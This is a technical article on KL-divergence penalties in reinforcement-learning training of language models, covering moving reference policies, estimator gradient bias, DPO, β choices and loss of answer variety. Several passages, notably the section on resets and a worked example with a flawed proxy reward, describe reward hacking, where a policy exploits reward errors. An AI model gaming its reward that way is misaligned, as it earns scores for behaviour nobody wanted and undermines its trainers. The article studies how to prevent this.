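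A limit on divergence allows a much larger total change when the reference moves each round than when it is fixed. Suppose the original policy succeeds once in 100 attempts and the limit is 0.1 nats. If divergence is measured from the original policy, the success rate can't exceed 0.08 however long training continues. If it is measured from the previous round's policy, the rate can reach 0.08 after the first round, then 0.23, 0.43, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.98. The seventh round can reach certain success, which is then only 0.02 nats away.

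Over several steps, many mirror-descent methods save computation by using the previous policy's advantages instead of solving the whole problem again. The β/K rule is then no longer exact, but the natural policy gradient, which has this form, still converges to a reward maximizer. Müller and Cayci note that standard mirror-descent theory does not apply directly, because the KL penalty summed over visited states is not always convex in the policy. They avoid this problem by describing policies by their state–action frequencies.

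An objective can also contain both kinds of penalty. Let β_F be the weight on KL divergence from the original reference and β_M the weight on divergence from the previous policy. For a single choice, each update gives

log π_{k+1} = ( β_F log π_ref + β_M log π_k + r ) / (β_F + β_M) + constant

When the policy stops changing, π_k and π_{k+1} are equal and β_M cancels. The limit is π_ref exp(r/β_F)/Z, so of the two references, only the fixed one affects the final policy. β_M affects how quickly the policy converges, because each update leaves a fraction β_M/(β_F + β_M) of the remaining gap in log-odds. With β_F = 0.1 and β_M = 0.9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

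### A penalty anchored at the policy that generated the data

KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), Zhang's method for language-model agents, is a recent example of a moving reference. An agent's episode can last minutes, so engineers let many workers generate episodes while a separate program updates the model. By the time an episode arrives, the model in training has changed from the copy that produced it. Even with identical parameters, the two copies can assign different probabilities because the software that generates text uses its own numerical shortcuts. The usual remedy is to weight each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities and clip extreme ratios, but clipping biases the update.

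KLPO instead measures the KL penalty from the sampler μ, the policy that generated the data. With f as the reward or advantage, the earlier equation linking the reward to the optimal policy becomes

β log( π*(a)/μ(a) ) = f(a) − c, where c = β log E_μ[exp(f/β)]

The method fits this equation to the sampler's data by least squares. The ratio of the two policies appears only inside a logarithm, as the quantity being fitted, so no sample needs an importance weight. The constant c is the soft value, β log Z. This is hard to compute, so KLPO replaces it with the intercept that best fits the current model π, E_μ[f] + β KL(μ‖π). When f is the advantage of a single token, the first term is zero and the second depends only on the two models' next-token probabilities.

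Suppose the sampler answers a problem correctly 20 percent of the time, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The optimal success rate for this step is 0.65, with c = 0.41. The equation holds for correct answers, where 0.5 log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59 = 1 − 0.41, and for wrong ones, where 0.5 log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41. If the optimal policy from each step becomes the sampler for the next, the success rate rises to 0.93 and then to 0.99.

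For one batch of data, the KL term in KLPO changes the optimum from 1 to 0.65. Over the whole run it affects only the pace, because the sampler is repeatedly replaced and the objective doesn't include the original model. Zhang identifies each step as an iteration of mirror descent. Old data slow this process but don't change its direction. If the sampler were always ten versions behind and every fit were exact, the log-odds would rise by 1/β every ten versions instead of every version. A batch drawn from several samplers has several targets, and the fitted model is a compromise between them. Keeping the final model near the original requires a second penalty with a fixed reference.

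### Resets during language-model training

Trainers of reasoning models usually replace the reference only occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on problems with checkable answers, with β = 0.001. Every 400 steps, the latest policy became the new reference. The researchers explain that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that they updated the reference to balance exploration against stability. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, though this gain reflects the entire training method, not just the resets.

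In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA study of prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs, with β = 0.0001. The training data were about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The researchers could do a "hard reset" when scores on validation problems fell or stopped improving, rather than at a fixed interval. A hard reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, clearing the running statistics it uses to scale updates.

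The first reset provides the clearest evidence because the other settings stayed the same. When the first run continued without a reset, validation scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, but after a hard reset they kept improving. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt or the maximum response length, so their gains have several possible causes. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model often failed to follow.

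Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that the KL term comes to dominate the loss in long runs, so that updates shrink. But the regularized optimum cannot easily explain why a reset helps. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats is only 0.01 of reward, and the optimal policy for the first reference already answers correctly almost every time on any problem that reference can realistically solve. The reset more likely helped by changing the path of training, and restarting the optimizer may have contributed as much as moving the reference.

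*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) leaves a similar ambiguity. Its method gradually trains a model to reason in another language, and late in training it resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both lowered performance substantially, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the reset and how much from removing the penalty.

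A moving average replaces these sudden changes with gradual ones. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference model's parameters as

θ_ref ← ρ θ_ref + (1 − ρ) θ

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy in training and ρ is slightly below 1. They analyse the gap between the two sets of parameters, assuming that the reward gradient g changes slowly. Let η be the learning rate and λ the sensitivity of the model's output probabilities to a change of parameters in a given direction. The gap in that direction settles at

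ηg / (1 − ρ + ηβλ)

With a fixed reference, ρ = 1 and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ) from the reference, where the penalty balances the reward gradient. With ρ below 1, this distance also becomes constant, but the policy and reference both keep moving. The policy's speed is (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + ηβλ) times its speed without a penalty, which is one half when ρ = 0.99 and ηβλ = 0.01. The process becomes unstable if ηβλ exceeds 1 + ρ in any direction.

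In Zhang and Ba's experiments, a moving-average reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. It also raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine from 31.2 to 34.8 percent over seven datasets. They also found that training collapsed without a small KL penalty when it updated all of a model's parameters. So even when a penalty leaves the reward-maximizing policy as the final target, it can determine whether training reaches that policy.

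### When resets and a lower β give different models

The K-round formula implies that resets and a lower β are interchangeable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on text summarization in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The proxy reward, which is the score used in training, matched the formula's prediction. But the true reward, which the proxy is meant to approximate, was higher with resets than in the equivalent run with a lower β. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference also helped less than resetting.

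The two procedures have the same optimum, so the difference must come from the networks that training reached. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely affect its score. A sharp peak in the proxy reward is suspicious because two nearly identical responses seldom differ greatly in quality. Their proof applies to normally distributed, continuous actions rather than text, and they acknowledge that a region can be flat and still have the wrong reward. For language models, they support the argument by showing that gradient size correlates with reward accuracy.

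### The protection lost at each reset

With a fixed reference, the objective penalizes the policy's whole distance from the original model. Resetting the reference to the current policy removes the penalty on everything learned so far, including any flawed behavior. Suppose a worthless kind of answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model, but a flaw in the proxy reward gives it 0.5 more reward than any other answer. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, always giving this answer would incur a penalty of 1.38, far more than the 0.5 it gains, and the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.00015. If the trainer resets the reference after each round, the probability rises to 0.02 after two rounds, 0.77 after three and 0.998 after four.

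*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for a fixed reference. A strong penalty towards a poor reference limits how much the policy can improve, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Resetting the reference moves training gradually from the first problem towards the second, so resets are safest when the reward is hard to exploit. DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards for its long reasoning runs. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores for behaviour nobody wanted.

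Resets also remove the pull that would reverse accidental changes. If random sampling makes one of two equally good answers rarer, a penalty towards a fixed reference pulls the policy back towards the original ratio, but after a reset it pulls towards the new one. A trainer can keep some protection by retaining a small penalty towards the original model, or by testing each new reference before adopting it. The test has to use a measure other than the training reward, because a policy that exploits a flaw in that reward will score well on it.

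## How the KL penalty enters language-model training

Trainers can't compute the regularized optimum directly because there are too many possible responses to list. Instead, they update the model in small steps, each based on a few sampled responses. The model approaches the optimum only if the gradient computed from those samples matches the objective's gradient. In several widely used training programs it doesn't, so the model moves towards a different policy.

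### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes several responses to each one. In RLHF a reward model scores them, and in RLVR a program checks the answers. The trainer then runs each response through both the policy and the reference model to obtain the log probability of every token. The difference between the two is the token's log-ratio:

ℓ_t = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

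Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the text before it. Adding up the log-ratios gives log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the whole response.

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.055, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer becomes 0.945.

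The trainer can apply this penalty in the reward or in the loss, the quantity the optimizer minimizes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, subtracts βℓ_t from the reward at each token. The penalty is then a plain number, like the score, and the update raises or lowers each token's log probability according to the rewards and penalties that follow it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reasoning models, adds the KL penalty to the loss as β times an estimate of the KL divergence, and the software differentiates this estimate along with the rest of the loss. The difference between a response's reward and the average reward for the same prompt determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response, and the penalty does not affect this difference.

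### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Engineers usually choose between three single-sample estimates that John Schulman described in a blog post. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled y, they are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL by definition, although a single value can be negative. The estimate k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because the reference probabilities add up to one, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL, but it is close when the two policies are close.

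k3 is attractive because its variance is low when the policy is close to the reference. With a policy of (0.55, 0.45) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.0050. The standard deviation of k1 is 0.10, twenty times the KL divergence itself, while that of k3 is 0.0007. This advantage disappears when the policy is further from the reference. With a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and the same reference, both standard deviations are about 0.66.

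### An accurate value can have the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an estimate with the right average need not have a gradient with the right average. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, since the policy appears in the formula and also determines which responses the trainer samples. For any estimate k, the full gradient of its average therefore has two parts:

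∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

When k is in the loss, differentiation gives only the first part, because the software treats the samples as fixed. When k is in the reward, the update contains only the second part. The table shows the gradients with respect to the log-odds of the first action, for a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5). When the optimizer minimizes the penalty, a positive gradient moves the policy towards the reference and a negative one moves it further away.

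| Estimate | Average value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |
| Exact reverse KL | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

When used in the loss, k1 imposes no penalty because its gradient, ∇log π(y), averages to zero over the policy's samples and only adds noise. The estimate k2 has the wrong value, but its gradient, log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, is exactly right.

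For k3 in the loss, the average gradient is

E[∇k3] = −E_π[ρ ∇log π] = −E_{π_ref}[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL, although the written objective contains the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos swap the two names.) The penalty's gradient comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which was added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant c leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the penalty's gradient by c.

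GRPO uses k3 in the loss, so for a single choice it converges to the forward-KL optimum. In the earlier right-or-wrong example with β = 0.1, where the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, the trained policy would succeed about 0.90 of the time instead of the 0.02 that the written objective implies.

Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a problem with 100 actions and random rewards, using four samples per gradient. The correct gradient brought the policy close to the intended optimum, and closer with more samples. Training with k3 in the loss led the policy to the forward-KL optimum, and more samples did not bring it nearer to the intended one.

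Putting k3 in the reward is worse. The table's entry of −0.202 is the reverse-KL gradient, 0.198, minus the forward-KL gradient, 0.400. For a single choice, the trainer therefore penalizes KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). This difference falls without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference sometimes gives approaches zero, so the penalty pushes the policy to stop giving that response.

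### Effects on trained models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, always sampling from the current policy. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, the only one of the four arrangements with an unbiased gradient. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and for Llama at three of the four values tested. This instability fits the calculation, since k1 in the loss adds noise that grows with β but does not pull the policy back toward the reference.

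Training with k3 in the loss was also stable. A forward-KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference, so a biased gradient does not by itself make training fail. But Shah and colleagues found that the unbiased arrangement produced better models, on mathematics and on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training task.

The two directions of KL differ little when the policy stays close to the reference. For a policy of (0.55, 0.45) and an evenly split reference, the reverse KL is 0.00501 and the forward KL is 0.00503. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two policies start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced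 the reverse KL, but k3 made little progress. Tang and Munos suspect that the difference may also appear in long reasoning runs, where a model can move far from its reference.

### Penalties on later tokens

Even k2 gives only part of the gradient when the software applies it separately to each token. An early token affects which text comes later, and so how large the later penalties will be. The full gradient gives each token the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones:

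Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} ℓ_s ) ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

A loss applied token by token keeps only the ℓ_t term of the inner sum. Liu, Gu and Liu found the same omission in common implementations of the entropy bonus.

Ignoring later penalties can change the optimum considerably. In the earlier two-step example, where winning after action a incurs a large penalty, the regularized optimal policy at β = 0.1 takes action a 17 percent of the time. Training that ignores later penalties produces a policy that takes it 95 percent of the time. This policy earns more reward than the intended one but lies much further from the reference.

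For text, k3 in the loss no longer corresponds exactly to the forward KL either, because the forward KL of whole responses averages over text sampled from the reference model, while GRPO averages over text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the token-by-token gradient of k3 is not the gradient of any established divergence between distributions over responses. Subtracting k1 from the reward and crediting each token with the total reward that follows it avoids both problems.

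### Samples from an older policy

To save time, trainers often generate a large batch of responses and use it for several updates. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, π_old, so each token needs the importance weight w = π/π_old. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but leaves it out of the KL term. The corrected KL term is w × k3.

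The weight also repairs the gradient. The samples no longer depend on the policy being updated, so differentiating w × k3 gives both parts of the full gradient for that token:

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − ρ) ∇log π = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

This holds even for the first update after sampling, when w equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, adopts this correction. It attributes unstable training to the original term's behaviour on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Suppose a sampled token has a probability of 0.0001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference. The gradient of the original k3 loss is then about 1,000 times ∇log π in magnitude. With the correction, the multiplier is w log 1,000, or about 6.9w.

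Another repair, used in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), keeps k3 for measuring the KL but takes the gradient from k2, which is unbiased for a single token when the samples come from the current policy. With samples from an older policy, some bias remains, though usually less than with k1 or k3. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for both the value and the gradient in language models that generate text by progressive denoising. Its method compares whole responses, where log-ratios can be large. If the reference's log probability is 10 nats higher than the policy's, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000.

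None of these token-level corrections fully accounts for long responses. An exact correction would multiply the weights of all tokens in a response, but Shah and colleagues note that this product varies too much to be practical when responses are long.

### Fitting the optimum directly

Some methods skip the cycle of sampling and scoring and fit the formula for the optimum to existing data. They start from the earlier equation for the reward:

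r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the unknown Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Let y_w be the response that a person preferred and y_l the other one. The usual model of preferences says that the probability of this choice is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Substituting the equation for each reward cancels β log Z(x), leaving the loss

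−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the scaled log-ratio of the policy replaces the reward. Minimizing it trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model or new samples.

Suppose the preferred response has a log-ratio of 2 and the other has −3. At β = 0.1 the scaled difference is 0.5, which gives the person's choice a predicted probability of 0.62. If people chose the first response 90 percent of the time, the loss would be smallest when the two log-ratios differed by (log 9)/β, or 22 nats. At β = 0.5 the loss would be smallest at a difference of 4.4 nats.

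The fitted difference between the two responses' log-ratios is finite only if each response wins some of the comparisons. If one response wins them all, increasing the difference in its favor always lowers the loss, and β no longer limits the change. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall while both responses become less likely, with the lost probability moving to responses that nobody has compared.

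Since Z cancels within each prompt, β can differ between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a stronger KL penalty to prompts that the reference policy already solves than to hard ones.

When each response has a numerical reward, a trainer can fit the equation by least squares instead, but must then deal with Z. With right-or-wrong rewards and a reference success rate of q,

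Z = 1 − q + q exp(1/β)

The trainer can estimate q by sampling from the reference before training, but this works poorly when successes are rare. If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 0.54. However, 32 samples contain no correct answer 72 percent of the time, and the estimate of β log Z is then zero. The target probabilities then add up to 221 instead of 1, so no policy can match them.

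Changing the reward can make it possible to calculate the normalizing constant Z in advance. Matrenok and colleagues use a response's win rate as its reward r, meaning the proportion of reference responses that it beats. If there are no ties, this win rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy for every prompt, so averaging exp(r/β) gives Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77.

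Zhang shows how several methods handle the same constant. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' rewards, so the constant cancels, as it does in DPO. SPPO also uses win rates, but its practical version sets the constant to one half. Under the even distribution just described, one half is reasonably close to the correct value of 0.54 at β = 1, but it is a poor approximation at β = 0.1.

### Changing β after training

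A trained model and its reference contain enough information to approximate the optimum at another β. Let π_β be the optimum at the training value. The reward enters only through π_β/π_ref, which is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising this ratio to the power β/β′ gives the factor exp(r/β′). Hence

π_β′ ∝ π_ref^(1 − β/β′) × π_β^(β/β′)

This is a weighted combination of the two models' log probabilities. Doubling β averages the two models' log probabilities. Halving β doubles the trained model's log probability and then subtracts the reference model's, which extends the change that training made.

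*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes this method so that engineers can compare many penalty strengths without training a model for each. The formula is exact for whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Mixing the two models' probabilities and normalizing the result at each token only approximates the formula.

In the earlier two-token example, where the response aa earns the highest reward, the optimum at β = 0.5 gives aa a probability of 0.534. At β = 0.25 the exact probability is 0.776, but mixing token by token gives 0.692. All of the error comes from the first token. A policy with a lower β is more likely to follow a with the better second token, which raises the value of starting with a, and the mixture omits this increase. At β = 1, mixing gives 0.405 and the exact probability is 0.387, a smaller error.

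The same problem arises when users lower a model's sampling temperature. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) points out that sharpening each token's distribution is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole responses.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, which real runs may not do. If the trained model's log-ratios are still proportional to the rewards, mixing produces optimal policies for other values of β, but those values depend on the β that the model effectively reached rather than the one in the configuration file.

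Mixing requires running two models, which roughly doubles decoding time and memory, according to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). That paper's method avoids this overhead by training a single model to imitate the token-by-token mixture, but the approximation remains.

### Values of β in use

Lambert notes that TRL, an open-source training library, once included a controller for β like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, but no longer does. Recent recipes usually fix β at a small value or at zero.

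| Recipe | Year | Penalty towards a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | β adjusted during training to reach a target KL |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | β = 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 2025 | β = 0.0001, with occasional resets |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | Strength varies by domain, weak or zero for mathematics |
| open-instruct, a training library | 2026 | β = 0.05, fixed |
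| GLM-5 | 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | None |
| TMax, for agents that use a command line | 2026 | β = 0 |

The β values are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Some versions of GRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If 1 percent of answers are correct, this makes the reward gap between right and wrong answers about ten times larger, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. If 50 percent are correct, the gap doubles, which is equivalent to halving β.

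If right and wrong answers differ by 1 in reward, even the largest β in the table leaves little objective bias in the success rate. At β = 0.05, the reverse-KL optimum answers correctly 99.8 percent of the time on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. Using k3 in the loss would reduce reward more, since the forward-KL optimum for a single choice has a success rate of about 95 percent.

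### Whether to keep the penalty for verifiable rewards

One argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy close to the original model. The penalty also requires computing a second model's log probabilities for every response. Training on the policy's own samples tends to keep the model close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among policies that solve a new task, this kind of training favours those closest to the original model.

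Training without a KL penalty can be stable, but this appears to depend heavily on the reward. Mittal and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems for 500 steps with β = 0. Qwen2.5 scored 66.8 percent on the MATH-500 test at a checkpoint chosen by early stopping and 66.9 percent at the end of training. Llama-3.2 scored 51.5 percent at both points. When the reward was instead the original model's log probability, Qwen's score fell from 63.5 percent at the early checkpoint to 19.6 percent at the end.

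In further tests, Mittal and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher and more stable scores. However, the reference in those tests was a sharpened version of the original model, and training towards that reference alone was unstable, so the result is weaker evidence against a penalty towards the original model itself.

The main argument for keeping a penalty is stability. Zhang and Ba report runs that collapsed without one, and Shah and colleagues report that a penalty can stabilize training on responses from much older policies. A penalty also affects which policy training ends at. Without one, how the model divides its probability among correct responses depends only on the optimizer's path.

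Lambert, one of the TMax developers, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe in their experiments but also lowered the reward. The team left the penalty out of the final recipe (β = 0).

Comparisons between complete algorithms are harder to interpret. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the following accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions after 400 training steps. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and RPG is their own method, used here with a correctly weighted reverse-KL penalty.

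| Method | KL penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | k3 in the loss, without the weight w | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | None | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| RPG | Reverse KL, with the weight w | 57.1% | 50.7% |

In these figures, DAPO, which drops GRPO's penalty, does better than GRPO, and RPG, which uses a correct penalty, does better still. These differences can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because DAPO and RPG also select prompts differently from GRPO and use wider clipping limits. RPG also measures its penalty from a regularly updated copy of the policy, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of a fixed reference. A direct test would change only β and keep the gradient correct.

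For agents that use tools, other methods now address part of the problem that the KL penalty once addressed. Lambert reports that the instability in TMax appeared in episodes with more than ten turns and was absent below five. He attributes such failures mainly to the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data, which a penalty towards the original model does not target. The training method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead discards a response if it has a negative advantage and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi also excludes data when the two policies differ too much.

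## What the penalty does to the variety of answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers more accurate but less varied. A trained model may beat the original when each gets one attempt at a problem, yet lose to it when each gets many. Engineers make this comparison with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that even a perfectly trained model would often lack variety, because under common settings the optimal policy itself puts nearly all its probability on one mode, a cluster of high-reward answers.

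### Variety at the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimal policy varied if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. The log-odds rule shows when this holds, because the optimal odds between two answers depend only on their reference odds and their reward difference divided by β.

If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, at every penalty strength β. A solution that was 15 times rarer than another before training is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, even with better exploration.

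When β is small, even a slight difference in reward greatly changes the odds between two responses. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. Learned reward models seldom give two responses the same score, so under a weak penalty the optimal policy can put nearly all its probability on a single response.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one simulation with 100 possible answers, the reference favours a mode with reward 0.75 over a mode with reward 1.0. Their log probabilities under the reference are about −4.05 and −5.95. The two modes are equally likely at the optimum when

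β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

| β | Optimal odds of the better mode over the more common one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion |

The simulated policies switched from favoring one mode to favoring the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, as the formula predicts. The two modes' probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. This range depends on the prompt's rewards and reference probabilities, so no single β can keep several good answers likely on every prompt.

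The title's claim that the objective is designed to collapse fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. When the correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps all of the reference's variety among them without adding any.

### Preference collapse

Human preferences provide a common source of small reward differences. Under the usual model of preferences, the gap between two rewards is the log odds that a person prefers the first response. If 51 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, the gap is log(51/49), or 0.04. With a uniform reference, the optimal policy's odds of A over B are then

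(51/49)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 51 to 49 split. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 60 percent of the time, and at β = 0.01 about 98 percent. A small β thus turns a nearly even division of opinion into nearly unanimous answers, a kind of bias that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose each person receives one response and the model has no information about who prefers which. The 98 to 2 policy gives 51.0 percent of people the response they prefer, compared with 50.0 percent for a policy that matches the split. But if each person asks for two responses, the matching policy shows both A and B half the time, while the 98 to 2 policy does so less than 4 percent of the time.

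Preference collapse also makes the policy sensitive to errors in the reward model. An error of 0.08 in the reward gap would turn a 51 to 49 preference for A into a preference of roughly 51 to 49 for B. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would switch from almost always giving A to almost always giving B.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

Some researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), does change the optimum. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

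Σ_a [ π(a) r(a) + β π_ref(a) log π(a) ]

Let Λ be the Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives r(a) + β π_ref(a)/π(a) = Λ, and therefore

π*(a) = β π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a))

If the reference gives some probability to a highest-reward action, Λ is larger than every reward and has exactly one valid value for each β. For the earlier example with reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 0.5, 1), β = 0.1 requires Λ = 1.011. The forward-KL optimum is (0.06, 0.06, 0.88), compared with (0.0003, 0.020, 0.980) under the reverse KL. The forward penalty keeps more variety here, but all of the extra probability goes to the two lower-reward answers.

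Between equally good answers, the forward penalty makes no difference. Their denominators are the same, so they keep their reference odds. The same is true of a wide family of penalties called f-divergences, which have the form Σ_a π_ref(a) f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) for a convex function f. Both directions of KL belong to this family, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. With any smooth, strictly convex f, setting the derivative to zero gives

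f′( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) = (r(a) − λ)/β

where λ is the same for every action. The ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability therefore depends only on the reward. None of these penalties lets a rare correct answer gain on a common one with the same reward. An entropy bonus does, because it flattens the reference.

### Why "mode seeking" and "mass covering" mislead

Textbooks call the reverse KL mode seeking and the forward KL mass covering. These names describe what happens when a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. Suppose the target has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the approximation must be a single normal distribution. Minimizing the reverse KL places the normal distribution over one peak. Minimizing the forward KL gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so it covers both peaks and the gap between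 them.

If a policy is flexible enough to represent both peaks, minimizing either divergence recovers both, because each divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target. GX-Chen and colleagues confirm this in a simulation that can adjust the probability of each value separately.

The names also make it easy to confuse the reference with the target. The penalty measures divergence from the reference, while the optimum, π*, is a different distribution that also depends on the reward. Maximizing the objective with a reverse-KL penalty is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). The forward penalty has no such equivalence. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the objective with a forward penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target, so this penalty need not produce the mass-covering behaviour associated with forward KL.

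This argument assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that training reaches it. A language model is far more flexible than a normal distribution, but it shares parameters between prompts and trains for a limited time, so the textbook description could still apply to part of its behaviour.

### Losses that the optimum cannot explain

Some reported losses of variety are larger than the optimal policy requires. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy has a higher success rate than the reference on every prompt that the reference solves sometimes but not always. For a success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p, so the optimal policy's pass@k is at least as high as the reference's for every k. If a trained model does worse than the reference at large k on its training prompts, it has not reached the optimum. If it does worse on other prompts, the cause is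 how training on one prompt affects another.

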